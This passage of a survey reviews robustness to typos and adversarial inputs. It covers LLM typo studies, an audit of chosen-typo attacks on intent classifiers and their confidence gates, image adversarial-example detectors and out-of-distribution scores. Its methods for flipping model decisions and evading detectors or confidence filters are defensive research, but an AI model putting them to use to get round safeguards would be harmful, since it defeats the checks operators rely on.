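The classifiers in the word-recogniser experiments date from 2019 or earlier, and later language models were trained on far more misspelled text. To find out how much typos still matter, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters in 12 languages. Their program imitates typing on each language's keyboard by simulating presses of neighbouring keys, dropping letters, and swapping adjacent letters only if different hands type them. It adds more errors to long words and leaves numbers unchanged. English readers judged 10 of 15 sentences with these errors natural, compared with about 5 of 15 when the errors were not based on the keyboard.

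With about one typo for every ten words, average scores fell by 3.7% to 9.9% relative to clean text, depending on the model family and size. The largest Gemma models lost 3.7% and the smallest lost 9.9%, while the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%. Training the models further to follow instructions and adding worked examples to the prompt both raised scores, but neither made the models more robust to typos.

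The effect of typos depends heavily on the task. At this typo rate, the Qwen models lost very little accuracy in judging whether one sentence follows from another, the task in the study closest to ordinary classification. Accuracy fell far more on mathematical word problems, where instruction-tuned Gemma models dropped from about 48% to 33% correct when the typo rate reached 40%.

The loss from typos also varies by language, though not in a simple order. Qwen lost 17.5% of its score in Bengali and 5.6% in English. Gemma lost 11.9% in Russian but scored slightly higher in English with typos than without, presumably by chance. How a tokeniser splits misspelled words may explain some of this variation, but the model families also differ in training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the tokeniser's effect.

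The kind of random error also affects accuracy. At a 40% typo rate, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model solved 42.7% of the mathematical problems when the errors resembled keyboard slips, but only 26.0% when they were unrelated to keyboard layout. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models' training data included realistic errors. Tests that use random letter errors probably overstate the harm from real typos.

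### Typos chosen to change a decision

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026), an audit, measures the effects of both random and chosen typos on typed decision models. These models take a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and return a probability for each answer in a single pass. They include Laya, which has open weights, and Jev, which is available only through its vendor's interface. In the main task, the model picks the right intent out of five, such as "remove a list" or "check the weather", for a command to a voice assistant.

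Random keyboard errors in 10% of the words lowered Jev's accuracy in Portuguese from 95.0% to 93.9%. Accuracy fell from 97.3% to 94.4% for a Laya model fine-tuned on 11,274 Portuguese commands.

The attacker, by contrast, looks for the single typo that most lowers the probability of the model's original answer, applies it, and repeats. Brom ran this search on 200 Portuguese commands. One typo changed the decision of the fine-tuned Laya on 27.5% of them, two typos changed 59% and three changed 77.5%. Without fine-tuning, the figures were 69%, 88% and 96%. In English, the misspelling in "open temprature" changed the decision from a weather query to a music request. Like the two-edit search of Pruthi and colleagues, this search is greedy, so the figures for two and three typos may be too low. Jev was tested only on random errors, so its smaller losses there don't measure its robustness to an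 attacker.

The model's confidence did not show which decisions were fragile, since the median probability before the attack was 0.9999 among the decisions that flipped. However, a confidence filter would check the altered text, not the original. In the three examples that Brom prints, the wrong answers had probabilities of 0.92, 0.33 and 0.90, so a threshold of 0.99 would have rejected all three. The search was designed only to change the answer. An attacker who also wanted to pass the filter could continue the search after the answer changed, as in the test by Yoo and colleagues.

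A separate guard against accidental typos now looks hard to justify in classification. In the earlier tests on film reviews, the word recogniser with the neutral fallback lowered accuracy on clean text by 2.0 points. Random typos lowered the fine-tuned Laya's accuracy by 2.9 points. If a guard lowered clean accuracy by the same 2.0 points and recovered everything lost to typos, it would improve overall accuracy only if more than about two in five messages contained this much noise. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different tasks.

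Where retraining is possible, training on noisy text seems a better remedy. When Brom added random errors to half of the training commands, accuracy on noisy Portuguese rose from 93.0% to 94.6%, with no measurable loss on clean text. There is no reason to expect the same benefit against typos chosen by an attacker. Training on random typos did not protect BERT from Pruthi and colleagues' attack, so a guard may still be worthwhile there.

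### Why a confidence gate breaks under noise

What Brom calls a gate works like the softmax detector of Hendrycks and Gimpel: if the model's highest probability, C, is below a threshold τ, the case goes to a person. The operator wants a promise about the accepted cases:

θ(τ) = P(answer is correct | C ≥ τ) ≥ α

With α = 95%, at most one accepted answer in twenty should be wrong. To choose the threshold τ, the operator collects examples with known answers. Taking the lowest threshold that reaches 95% accuracy on those examples is unreliable, because it may have reached 95% by luck. A method called Learn then Test starts from the highest threshold and works down. At each threshold, it counts the n accepted examples and the c correct answers among them, then computes the chance of getting at least c right if the true accuracy were only α. It stops when that chance exceeds 5%. Even with no errors,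 a threshold needs at least 59 accepted examples to pass, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

The simple rule violated the guarantee in 147 of 190 evaluations without noise, while Learn then Test violated it in none. But the guarantee holds only if later inputs come from the same source as the calibration examples. Brom chose thresholds on clean commands and applied them to commands with typos in 10% of the words, some adjacent words swapped, and no accents, capitals or punctuation. The last two columns show how often a threshold violated the 95% guarantee over repeated calibration samples. These results are for a close variant of Learn then Test, but the original method also failed under the same conditions.

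| Model and language | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Promise broken, clean | Promise broken, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 0% | 15% |
| Jev, English | 96.1% | 94.8% | 0% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned Laya, Portuguese | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned Laya, English | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 97% |

The fine-tuned Laya is the most accurate model on clean text, but its gate fails most often. On clean Portuguese its overall accuracy already exceeds 95%, so calibration sets a threshold that accepts about 999 commands in 1,000. The gap between θ(τ) and α, which Brom calls the slack, is only about 2.3 points. Noise lowers accuracy by 3.4 points, and the gate accepts nearly all of the new errors.

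Jev reaches the same 93.9% on noisy Portuguese, but its guarantee fails far less often. Its clean accuracy was so close to the target that calibration had to set a stricter threshold, which rejected about 25 commands in 1,000 and probably also caught some of the errors caused by noise. A more accurate model can therefore end up with a gate that is less reliable on noisy text. Brom recommends calibrating on text that resembles real traffic, including typos. These results are exploratory and come from a single task, but the same slack calculation would apply to any gate that accepts nearly everything.

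### Overcorrection in specialist text

Spelling correction is riskier in biomedical text, where many correct words look like mistakes. IL-6 and IL-8 are different proteins whose names differ by one character, and a corrector that replaced one with the more common name would change the meaning of the sentence without leaving a sign. A recogniser limited to 10,000 everyday words would fail to recognise most gene names.

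Hassan, Wong and Woh (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, designed a correction layer that leaves a word alone when in doubt. It targets damage from scanning and from extracting text out of PDF files, such as "remdesivlr" for the drug remdesivir, rather than typing errors. For a suspect word t, it collects known words within two edits and scores each candidate c:

s(c) = λ₁ log P(c) + λ₂ log P(p, c) + λ₃ log P(c, n) − α · ED(t, c)

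P(c) reflects how common c is in the collection. The next two terms reflect how often c follows the preceding word p and precedes the next word n. ED is the number of edits, α here is the penalty for each edit, and the λ values set the weights. The layer changes a word only if the best candidate scores higher than the original by a fixed margin.

The layer also never edits words of three characters or fewer, and it preserves capitalised abbreviations and codes that mix letters with digits, such as IL-6. It requires a larger margin to replace a word already in the vocabulary, because the word may be a rare term used correctly. For each candidate, the layer logs the scores, the rules that applied and the decision, so that a reviewer can trace any edit. One of the printed examples seems to conflict with these rules, because the layer turns "C0vid-l9" into "COVID-19". The paper does not explain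 how the layer tells a damaged code from an intact one.

On 2,104 hand-picked test cases, the layer corrected 94.6% of the artificial errors and made no harmful edits to words it should have left alone. But if half of the cases tested such words, the true rate of harmful edits could still be as high as 0.3%.

The correction layer improved classification only slightly. Hassan and colleagues sorted 10,000 biomedical abstracts into three topics with a simple classifier based on word counts. They measured macro-F1, the average across classes of a score that reflects both missed cases and false positives. Damaging the text lowered macro-F1 from 0.7732 to 0.7654, and correction raised it to 0.7717. Passing clean text through the layer lowered it by 0.0011, so the layer would help overall once about 15% of documents had this level of damage.

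Correction made no clear difference to the results of BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical text, on 103 real abstracts. Hassan and colleagues attribute this to BioBERT's word pieces, which often leave enough of a damaged word intact to recognise. Word pieces made BERT easier to attack in the earlier tests, but an attacker can try many misspellings of a word instead of the single one a scanner produces.

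## Image detectors tested on fixed attacks

Pixels can't be checked against a dictionary, so an image detector has to look for other signs of tampering. The detectors published in 2017 and 2018 mostly used one of three methods. Some are networks trained to recognise altered images, some measure how far an input lies from the training data, and others check whether the classifier's output changes when the image is changed slightly. The early tests relied heavily on fixed attacks, and many of the results looked very good.

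### Networks trained on altered images

Metzen and colleagues attached their side network to a 32-layer classifier that labelled 91.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They trained the side network on 45,000 images and an altered copy of each. For the test, they mixed unseen images with their altered copies in equal numbers and measured how often the side network correctly identified an image as altered or unaltered. Guessing would score 50%.

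The attacks were the one-step fast gradient sign method, its iterative version, and DeepFool. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear near the current image, moves the image just far enough to cross the nearest class border under that assumption, and repeats. It stops once the classifier's label changes, so its changes to the image tend to be small. The L-infinity versions of the other two attacks could shift a colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255. Even so, the side network was right more than 80% of the time against every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% of the time against those that cut it below 10%. It worked best on a middle layer for most attacks and on a later layer for DeepFool.

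Metzen and colleagues repeated the test with a different classifier on ten randomly drawn classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The side network's accuracy was at least 85% except against the L2 version of the iterative attack at its smallest budget, where it did no better than guessing. A side network trained on the same attack at three times the budget reached 78% accuracy on the small changes, so these changes were detectable even though the first side network had not learned to detect them.

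A real attacker may not use the attack that the detector trained on. The table shows percent accuracy on the ImageNet classes, with training attacks in the columns and test attacks in the rows.

| Tested on | Fast | Iterative, L-infinity | Iterative, L2 | DeepFool, L2 | DeepFool, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 89 | 88 | 63 | 84 | 89 |
| Iterative, L-infinity | 84 | 87 | 61 | 81 | 89 |
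| Iterative, L2 | 66 | 74 | 90 | 88 | 87 |
| DeepFool, L2 | 61 | 66 | 78 | 85 | 81 |
| DeepFool, L-infinity | 80 | 83 | 69 | 83 | 91 |

A side network trained on the fast method classifies 89% of images correctly when tested against that method and 61% against the L2 version of DeepFool. The clean images and the false alarms on them are the same in both tests, so the 28-point loss comes entirely from the altered images. Because these make up half the total, the detection rate drops by 56 points.

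Metzen and colleagues conclude that detectors transfer best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. Here the detectors trained on DeepFool did well against every attack. On CIFAR-10, though, they did poorly against the other attacks, while those trained on the iterative attack did fairly well against DeepFool. Results on one dataset therefore would not have identified the best training attack for the other. Detectors trained on small changes also caught larger ones, but those trained on large changes often missed smaller ones.

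Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, build the detector into the classifier as one extra class. They train a classifier as usual, make adversarial examples from its training data, and train a new classifier on the original data and the adversarial examples, which are all labeled as the extra class. Because this requires full retraining, it only loosely counts as adding a detector to a trained classifier.

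On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, the new classifier put at least 99.8% of images from the fast gradient sign method in the extra class, along with about 0.5% of clean images. Its accuracy on clean digits was between 98.0% and 98.8%, compared with 99.2% for the original. The second attack, JSMA, changes only a few pixels, at each step picking the pair that most favours a chosen wrong class. The new classifier put 83.8% of those images in the extra class and labelled nearly all the rest as the wrong digit.

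A classifier trained on JSMA images caught between 77% and 99.6% of images from the fast method, depending on the budget, but one trained on the fast method caught only 9.6% of JSMA images. This is probably because the fast method shifts nearly every pixel by the same amount, so a network can learn to spot that pattern without learning to detect the handful of pixels that JSMA alters.

The extra class helped less with Android malware, where the attacker edits features of an app. JSMA fooled the retrained model no less often, but it had to change 5.8 features on average instead of 2.3.

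Gong, Wang and Ku proposed a simpler variant in the same year. As Carlini and Wagner describe it, a separate network classifies the image as clean or adversarial without using any of the main classifier's inner values, and the main classifier does not change.

### Distance from the training data

A detector trained on known attacks may learn only the habits of those attacks. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, instead ask whether an input resembles the training images of the class that the classifier gave it. This is the idea that Yoo and colleagues later used for text. Let φ(x) be the values in the classifier's last hidden layer, t the predicted class and X_t the training images of that class. The kernel density score is

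K(x) = Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² ), summed over all xᵢ in X_t

and the detector rejects the input if K(x) is too low. Each training image adds something between 0 and 1, depending on how close it is. With σ = 1, an image at distance 1 adds 0.37, one at distance 2 adds 0.018 and one at distance 3 adds about 0.0001, so in practice only near neighbours count. The width σ needs tuning. If it is too small, even clean images fall into gaps between training examples, and if it is too large, the score barely varies.

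Suppose an attack turns a picture of a cat into a "dog". The altered picture has left the region of the cats, but the score only works if it has also stayed well away from the real dogs. Feinman and colleagues expected some adversarial examples to end up close to the wrong class, and they added a second score for these. Dropout is a training method that switches off random units in the network. They leave it on, run the same image through 50 times, and measure how much the outputs vary:

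U(x) = (1/T) Σ ‖ŷⱼ‖² − ‖ (1/T) Σ ŷⱼ ‖²

Here ŷⱼ is the vector of class probabilities from run j, and T = 50. If all the runs agree, U is zero.

A logistic regression, which is a weighted sum turned into a probability, combines the two scores. Feinman and colleagues fitted it to images from all the attack methods in the test, so their description of the method as oblivious to the attack is true only of each score separately. But their clean set was harder than most. Half of its images had random noise of about the same size as the attacks' changes, so a detector could not succeed just by detecting disturbed pixels. The table gives the AUROC in percent. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

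| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 90.6 | 72.2 | 89.0 |
| Iterative, stops when the label flips | 97.2 | 81.1 | 82.1 |
| Iterative, continues well past that point | 82.1 | 95.4 | 99.9 |
| JSMA | 98.1 | 91.5 | 91.3 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 97.9 | 92.2 | 92.8 |

The two iterative rows show why one score was not enough. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty rose for 83.4% of the images when the attack stopped at the decision boundary, but for only 4.0% when it continued, because the classifier became more confident in the wrong class than it had been in the right one. Density still fell for 98.8% of the images in the continued attack, because they had moved far into the wrong class's region, to a part with hardly any training images.

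Local intrinsic dimensionality, which Ma and colleagues introduced as a detector in 2018, uses the spacing of the neighbours rather than their closeness. On a line, the number of points within distance r grows in proportion to r. On a surface it grows with r², and in m dimensions with rᵐ. One can therefore estimate m from the distances r₁ ≤ … ≤ r_k between an input and its k nearest clean examples:

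LID(x) = − [ (1/k) Σ log( rᵢ / r_k ) ]⁻¹

Distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to an input's nearest neighbours give an estimated dimension of 1.7, while distances of 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4.0 give about 26. Multiplying every distance by ten changes neither estimate. The reasoning is that natural images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, and that an attacker can step off that surface in almost any direction, to a point where the neighbours are all about equally far away. The detector computes the estimate at several layers of the classifier and feeds the results into a logistic regression, so it needs examples of attacks for training, as does the combined detector of Feinman and colleagues.

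### Comparing an image with a simplified copy

Xu, Evans and Qi took a different route in 2018 with feature squeezing. It runs the classifier on the image and on simplified copies of it, made by rounding colours to fewer levels or by smoothing neighbouring pixels together. If p(x) is the vector of class probabilities and s is a way of simplifying, the score is the largest disagreement:

score(x) = maxₛ Σᵢ | pᵢ(x) − pᵢ(s(x)) |

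The detector's score is the sum of the absolute differences between the classifier's probabilities for an image and for a simplified copy of it, and runs from 0 to 2. If the classifier gives an altered digit an 80% chance of being a 3 and a 20% chance of being an 8, then gives the simplified copy 30% and 70%, the score is 1. A clean digit should get nearly the same probabilities both times. The threshold can be set from clean images alone, so the detector needs no adversarial examples for training.

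Rounding removes more of an attack from handwritten digits than from photographs. Most pixels in a handwritten digit are close to black or white, so two levels are enough, and a pixel that an attacker raises from 0 to 0.3 is rounded back to 0. Photographs need more levels. With 32 levels per colour, neighbouring levels are about 3.2% of the full range apart, and a shift of 8/255 still moves roughly 97% of values to a different level. With 16 levels, the same shift moves about 47% of values, but each changes by 6.7%, and the photograph also loses detail.

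MagNet, by Meng and Chen (2017), learns to simplify images using an autoencoder, a network that encodes an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder trains only on clean images, so it should rebuild those well and unusual ones badly. MagNet rejects an image x if the rebuilt version A(x) differs too much from it. A second check compares the classifier's probabilities for x and A(x), much as feature squeezing does, and can reveal a change too small to spoil the reconstruction. If the image passes, the classifier gets A(x) instead of x. This last step corrects the input, as the word recogniser does, which is why Wiyatno and colleagues list MagNet among the methods that make classifiers more robust and feature squeezing among the detectors.

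Carlini and Wagner tested an even cruder simplification, which replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it. This blur corrected the classifier's mistakes on 80% of their adversarial images, but those images had only just crossed the class border. To make images that still fooled the classifier after the blur, they raised κ, the setting for a more confident mistake, which left the images three times as far from the originals. An attack can therefore beat this kind of comparison by aiming for high confidence, even if it doesn't take the comparison into account.

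### Re-tests with a stronger fixed attack

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods, mostly using their own reimplementations. They began with a fixed attack, their own, aimed only at the main classifier. The table below gives detection rates, with false-alarm rates where Carlini and Wagner report them. Li and Li's detector runs a chain of simple classifiers on the inner layers and accepts an image only if all of them accept it. Its figures in the table are for the first classifier in the chain.

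| Detector | Simpler attacks | Stronger attack, MNIST | Stronger attack, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse) | nearly 100% | 98.5% | 70%, with 40% false alarms |
| Separate network (Gong) | nearly 100% | 98% | 70%, with 40% false alarms |
| Side network (Metzen) | 99% | no figure | 81%, with 28% false alarms |
| Chain on inner layers (Li) | 80%, with no false alarms (ImageNet) | 62%, with 37% false alarms | 56%, with 40% false alarms |
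| Dropout uncertainty (Feinman) | 96%, with under 1% false alarms (MNIST) | 75% | 95% |
| Kernel density (Feinman) | no figure | works | does not work |

The side network's detection rate fell from 99% to 81%, but its false-alarm rate of 28% matters more. If one image in a hundred were adversarial, only about 3% of the network's alarms would be genuine. On equal numbers of clean and altered images, the mix that Metzen and colleagues used, these rates give an accuracy of 76.5%. They had reported more than 90% for attacks that fooled the classifier this thoroughly.

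Difficulty in training may explain some of that gap. Carlini and Wagner found the side network very hard to train and report the best version they managed, and Metzen and colleagues had run into a case where training failed although the trace was there. Still, a defender would face the same difficulty. Training difficulty does not explain the poor results of the extra class and the separate network on CIFAR-10, although their designers had not claimed that they would work there.

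On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image had a higher density score than the original in 80% of cases, so the detector would have rated it the more natural of the two. This seems to contradict Feinman and colleagues, who found a lower density for 92.4% of the images they made with an attack of the same name.

However, the two groups used different versions of the attack. Feinman and colleagues used one that changes a few pixels by a lot, with an average L2 distance of 2.70 from the original image. Carlini and Wagner used the L2 version, which had an average distance of 0.169 on their undefended CIFAR-10 network. If both groups scaled pixels the same way, that is a sixteenth of the size. The classifiers also differed. Feinman and colleagues' was 82.6% accurate on clean images, and Carlini and Wagner's was 91.5% accurate. The experiments can't separate the effects of these differences, but the smaller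 change better indicates what an attacker can do.

Dropout uncertainty is the exception, catching fewer of the stronger attack's images on MNIST but 95% of them on CIFAR-10. This is probably because the attack stops close to the class border, where switching off a few units easily changes the classifier's answer. In the tests by Feinman and colleagues, the continued iterative attack pushed images well past the border, and the same score failed almost completely. Neither attack was designed to evade the detector.

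Grosse and colleagues had also tried to detect attacks by testing whole sets of images. They used maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical test that compares two sets using the function whose averages over them differ most. With 50 to 100 adversarial images, the test could usually detect that a set did not come from the training data, but it could not identify which images were adversarial. Carlini and Wagner applied the test to the stronger attack and found no significant difference with 100 MNIST images, or even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

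### Blank borders in MNIST

One detector succeeded because of the dataset. In a separate workshop paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel had analyzed images with principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mix of fixed patterns, ordered by how much the training images vary along them. MNIST images have 784 pixels and therefore 784 patterns. The early patterns contributed about equally to clean and adversarial digits, but the late patterns contributed far more to the adversarial ones.

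Carlini and Wagner reproduced this and looked for the cause. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a blank frame, so pixels near the edge are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 patterns consist mostly of these edge pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training set. A typical attack changes every pixel a little, including those at the edge, so it introduces patterns that are absent from clean digits.

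In effect, the detector checked whether the border was blank. Faint grey specks left by a scanner would presumably trigger it too, and an attacker could evade it by leaving the border unchanged. CIFAR-10 photographs fill the whole frame, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images on that dataset.

They recommend never evaluating a detector on MNIST alone. A control set of noisy images, like the one Feinman and colleagues used, would also have helped here, since random noise disturbs the border just as an attack does.

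### Newer detectors and unseen attacks

Papers on later detectors often include tests on attacks missing from the training data. In *Discerning the Chaos*, Jain, Roy and colleagues (2024) sort images into original, deliberately attacked and accidentally noisy. A system could then block only the attacked images and let the noisy ones through, since noise does little harm. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, random noise lowered a gender classifier's accuracy only from 99.6% to about 98%, whereas the attacks lowered it to less than 6%.

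The detector was trained on two attacks and two kinds of noise. On CelebA it recognised more than 99.9% of images from three unseen attacks, but all three closely resembled attacks it had been trained on. A second version, for a different set of faces, was trained on the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool. It recognised 95.1% of images from projected gradient descent and 84.2% from Carlini and Wagner's attack, but put 8.1% of the original images in the wrong group. As in the transfer tests by Metzen and colleagues, results were best on attacks that resembled the training attacks.

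In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) protect CLIP and similar models, a newer kind of classifier. These models turn images and text into vectors in the same space. They classify a photograph by comparing its vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a ship", one for each class, and picking the closest. An attacker alters the image so that the wrong phrase is closest. The detector compares the image with 70 other phrases, about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants, on the assumption that the attack will have changed these similarities too.

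It boils the 70 similarities down to a profile of 43 numbers. Most of them describe how strongly the image matches each of the seven categories. Others check whether phrases with related meanings get similar values, using a network of links between neighbouring phrases:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ)², summed over linked pairs

Here sᵢ is the image's similarity to phrase i, and Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link. If an image matches one phrase well and a near-synonym badly, E rises. Two of the numbers measure how far the strongest categories' values are from those on clean images, using the Mahalanobis distance, which is more common in work on unfamiliar data. Two more measure how much the profile changes when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or adjusted in contrast, which is the idea behind feature squeezing. A small trained network turns the profile into a score.

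Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the detector against five attacks on three datasets with three image encoders. Its AUROC was between 91.0% and 99.95% when it was trained and tested on the same attack, and between 90.1% and 99.8% when it was trained only on projected gradient descent and tested on the other four. The table gives the AUROC in percent for CIFAR-10 and one type of encoder. The softmax column shows the plain confidence detector, and the last column shows results when the attacker also optimises against the detector.

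| Attack | Trained on same attack | Trained on projected gradient descent | Softmax | Detector-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 98.9 | 98.9 | 90.0 | 82.4 |
| The same with momentum | 98.6 | 95.1 | 92.6 | no figure |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 99.6 | 90.4 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Bending the image's shape | 99.9 | 96.6 | 94.0 | 76.9 |
| AutoAttack (a combination of attacks) | 99.0 | 97.8 | 94.4 | no figure |

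Transfer to unseen attacks is much better than in 2017, but the test used only one main perturbation budget per dataset, about 10/255 for CIFAR-10. The results therefore don't show whether the detector would catch smaller changes than it trained on, which gave the side network of Metzen and colleagues trouble. The test also used a weaker version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which kept the constant c at 5 and was set to produce a fairly confident mistake, whereas the original searches for the c that gives the smallest change.

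The plain softmax detector is more competitive than it appears in the table. On Tiny-ImageNet it beat the response profiles in 6 of 15 combinations of attack and encoder, without any training. It also took about 6 milliseconds per image, compared with 29 for the full profile, which runs the encoder four times. The extra runs do improve detection. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the category numbers alone caught 74.1% of attacked images. Adding the two numbers for shifts and blurs raised this to 88.3%, and the full profile caught 92.9%.

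Against the detector-aware attacks, the new detector's average AUROC was 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10, another set of small photographs. Under the same protocol, kernel density scored 68.9% and 75.2%, and local intrinsic dimensionality scored 65.6% and 64.8%. The new detector still scored higher than both, but its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 16 to 23 points lower than against the fixed attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far say little about how the detector-aware attacks worked, and a better attack could lower the scores further.

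### How far a fixed-attack result reaches

A fixed attack produces one altered version of each image, out of a huge number that would fool the classifier. Which version it produces depends partly on arbitrary settings. In tests by Feinman and colleagues, running the same attack for longer raised the AUROC from 81.1% to 95.4% on CIFAR-10 and lowered it from 97.2% to 82.1% on MNIST. A detection rate against one fixed attack is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will do against another, even if attackers don't know about the detector. A failure against a fixed attack, such as the density score's on CIFAR-10, is more conclusive.

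Good results on fixed attacks matter to someone who expects careless attackers who download a public tool and run it with its default settings. In a note on their own detector, Grosse and colleagues accept that attacks based on optimisation can get around it, but add that these take more computation. How much more depends on the detector, and an attacker has to run the search only once if the resulting images also fool other copies of the system.

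## Scores for unfamiliar inputs tested on natural data

A classifier can receive unfamiliar data without any attacker involved, as when someone uploads a photograph of a kitchen to an animal classifier by mistake. Whether a detector flags the photograph depends largely on how closely it resembles the training images. Most detectors for this problem leave the trained classifier unchanged and compute a score from its logits or from its features, the values in the last hidden layer that determine the logits. All detection rates below are at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

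### The highest class probability

The simplest score is the highest softmax probability, maxᵢ pᵢ, which Hendrycks and Gimpel tested on images, text and speech. It had an AUROC of 95% against photographs of scenes with a CIFAR-10 classifier, and 91% with a classifier for CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs in 100 classes. On text, the AUROC was 95% for a film-review classifier given product reviews, but 75% for a newsgroup classifier given posts on five subjects missing from its training data. Later methods usually beat this score, though *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) called it "nontrivial to surpass" as a general-purpose baseline.

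Hendrycks and Gimpel also built a detector that uses more of the network. They trained a decoder to reconstruct familiar inputs from the classifier's inner values. They then froze the classifier and decoder and trained a few extra layers, called the abnormality module, to tell clean training examples from distorted copies. Like MagNet, the module can use the difference between an input and its reconstruction.

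For handwritten digits, the distorted copies were blurred, rotated or noisy. The average AUROC over five unfamiliar sets rose from 93% to 100% (rounded). For a network that labels short stretches of speech, the average rose from 80% to 97%. The module had trained on artificial noise and was tested on Chinese speech and on recordings with background noise from places such as airports and restaurants.

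The distorted speech raised the classifier's error only from 29.7% to 30.4%, so a system that rejected those recordings would discard answers nearly as accurate as its usual ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel argue that knowing an input is unusual can still be important. That may be true for monitoring, but it helps little when the goal is to prevent errors.

### Temperature and a small change to the input

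ODIN, the detector of Liang and colleagues, changes the softmax score in two ways. It divides the logits by a constant T, called the temperature, before computing the probabilities:

Sᵢ(x; T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and the highest probability depends mostly on the gap between the largest logit and the second largest. At a large T, how inputs rank by this probability depends almost entirely on the average gap between the largest logit and all the others.

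The average gap can be more informative because some familiar classes resemble each other. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a picture of a dog had similar logits for "dog" and "cat" and much lower ones for vehicles. An unfamiliar image had one large logit, and the rest were close to each other.

Suppose the dog has logits of 10, 8 and 0, and the unfamiliar image has 6, 3 and 3. The ordinary softmax gives them top probabilities of 88% and 91%, so the dog looks more suspicious. The top logit exceeds the other two by an average of 6 for the dog and 3 for the unfamiliar image. With T = 1,000, the top probabilities become 33.47% and 33.40%. The dog now scores higher, so a threshold can separate the two images even though the difference is small.

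ODIN also changes the input slightly before scoring it:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

Here S is the top probability. This step makes the classifier more confident in the label it has already chosen, while the fast gradient sign method uses the same kind of step to cause errors. For small ε, log S rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. That sum tends to be larger for familiar images, so their scores rise more. If ε is too large, the approximation fails and detection gets worse.

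### Near and far unfamiliar data

How well these scores work depends on whether the unfamiliar data is near to or far from the training data. Far data, such as random noise or street scenes shown to a classifier of animals, looks quite different from the training set. Near data has the same style and similar content, and may differ only in its classes. The table gives percentage results from Liang and colleagues, all for the same type of network. TinyImageNet is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and LSUN contains photographs of scenes.

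| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, ODIN | Detection rate, softmax | Detection rate, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, resized | 95.4 | 99.2 | 66.4 | 96.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, resized | 94.1 | 98.5 | 59.2 | 92.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.0 | 89.8 | 42.9 | 52.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 81.8 | 99.6 | 4.6 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 70.4 | 90.7 | 17.8 | 55.7 |
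| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 76.1 | 76.7 | 18.2 | 18.6 |
| 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 20 classes | 76.6 | 77.8 | 15.9 | 18.9 |

ODIN's large gains are all on data far from the training set. When the unfamiliar images come from the other CIFAR set or from held-out classes, it adds between 0.4 and 9.9 points to the detection rate. A classifier trained on 80 classes of CIFAR-100 produced similar logits for an apple, which was one of those classes, and an unfamiliar red pepper. No score computed from the logits alone can separate such images well, because the logits no longer contain the information that distinguishes them.

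Far data is not always easy to detect, however. With its threshold set to reject 5% of real CIFAR-100 photographs, the softmax detector rejected only 4.6% of pure noise images. Its AUROC on the same data was still 81.8%, because most photographs scored above the noise. But the least confident 5% of photographs determine the threshold, and they scored below nearly all of the noise.

Unfamiliar text is also harder to detect when it is closer to the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network on newspaper text to label each word's part of speech. The softmax score had an AUROC of 80% against words from tweets and 61% against words from weblogs, which are closer in style to newspapers. The network's average confidence on the weblogs was 93%. Near data does less harm in this case because the part-of-speech labels still apply to words in weblogs, while none of the 80 classes is correct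 for the red pepper.

### Energy and the overall level of the logits

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replace the highest probability with a quantity called energy:

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

The detector rejects inputs with high energy. Larger logits mean lower energy, and when one logit is much larger than the rest, the energy almost exactly equals the negative of that logit.

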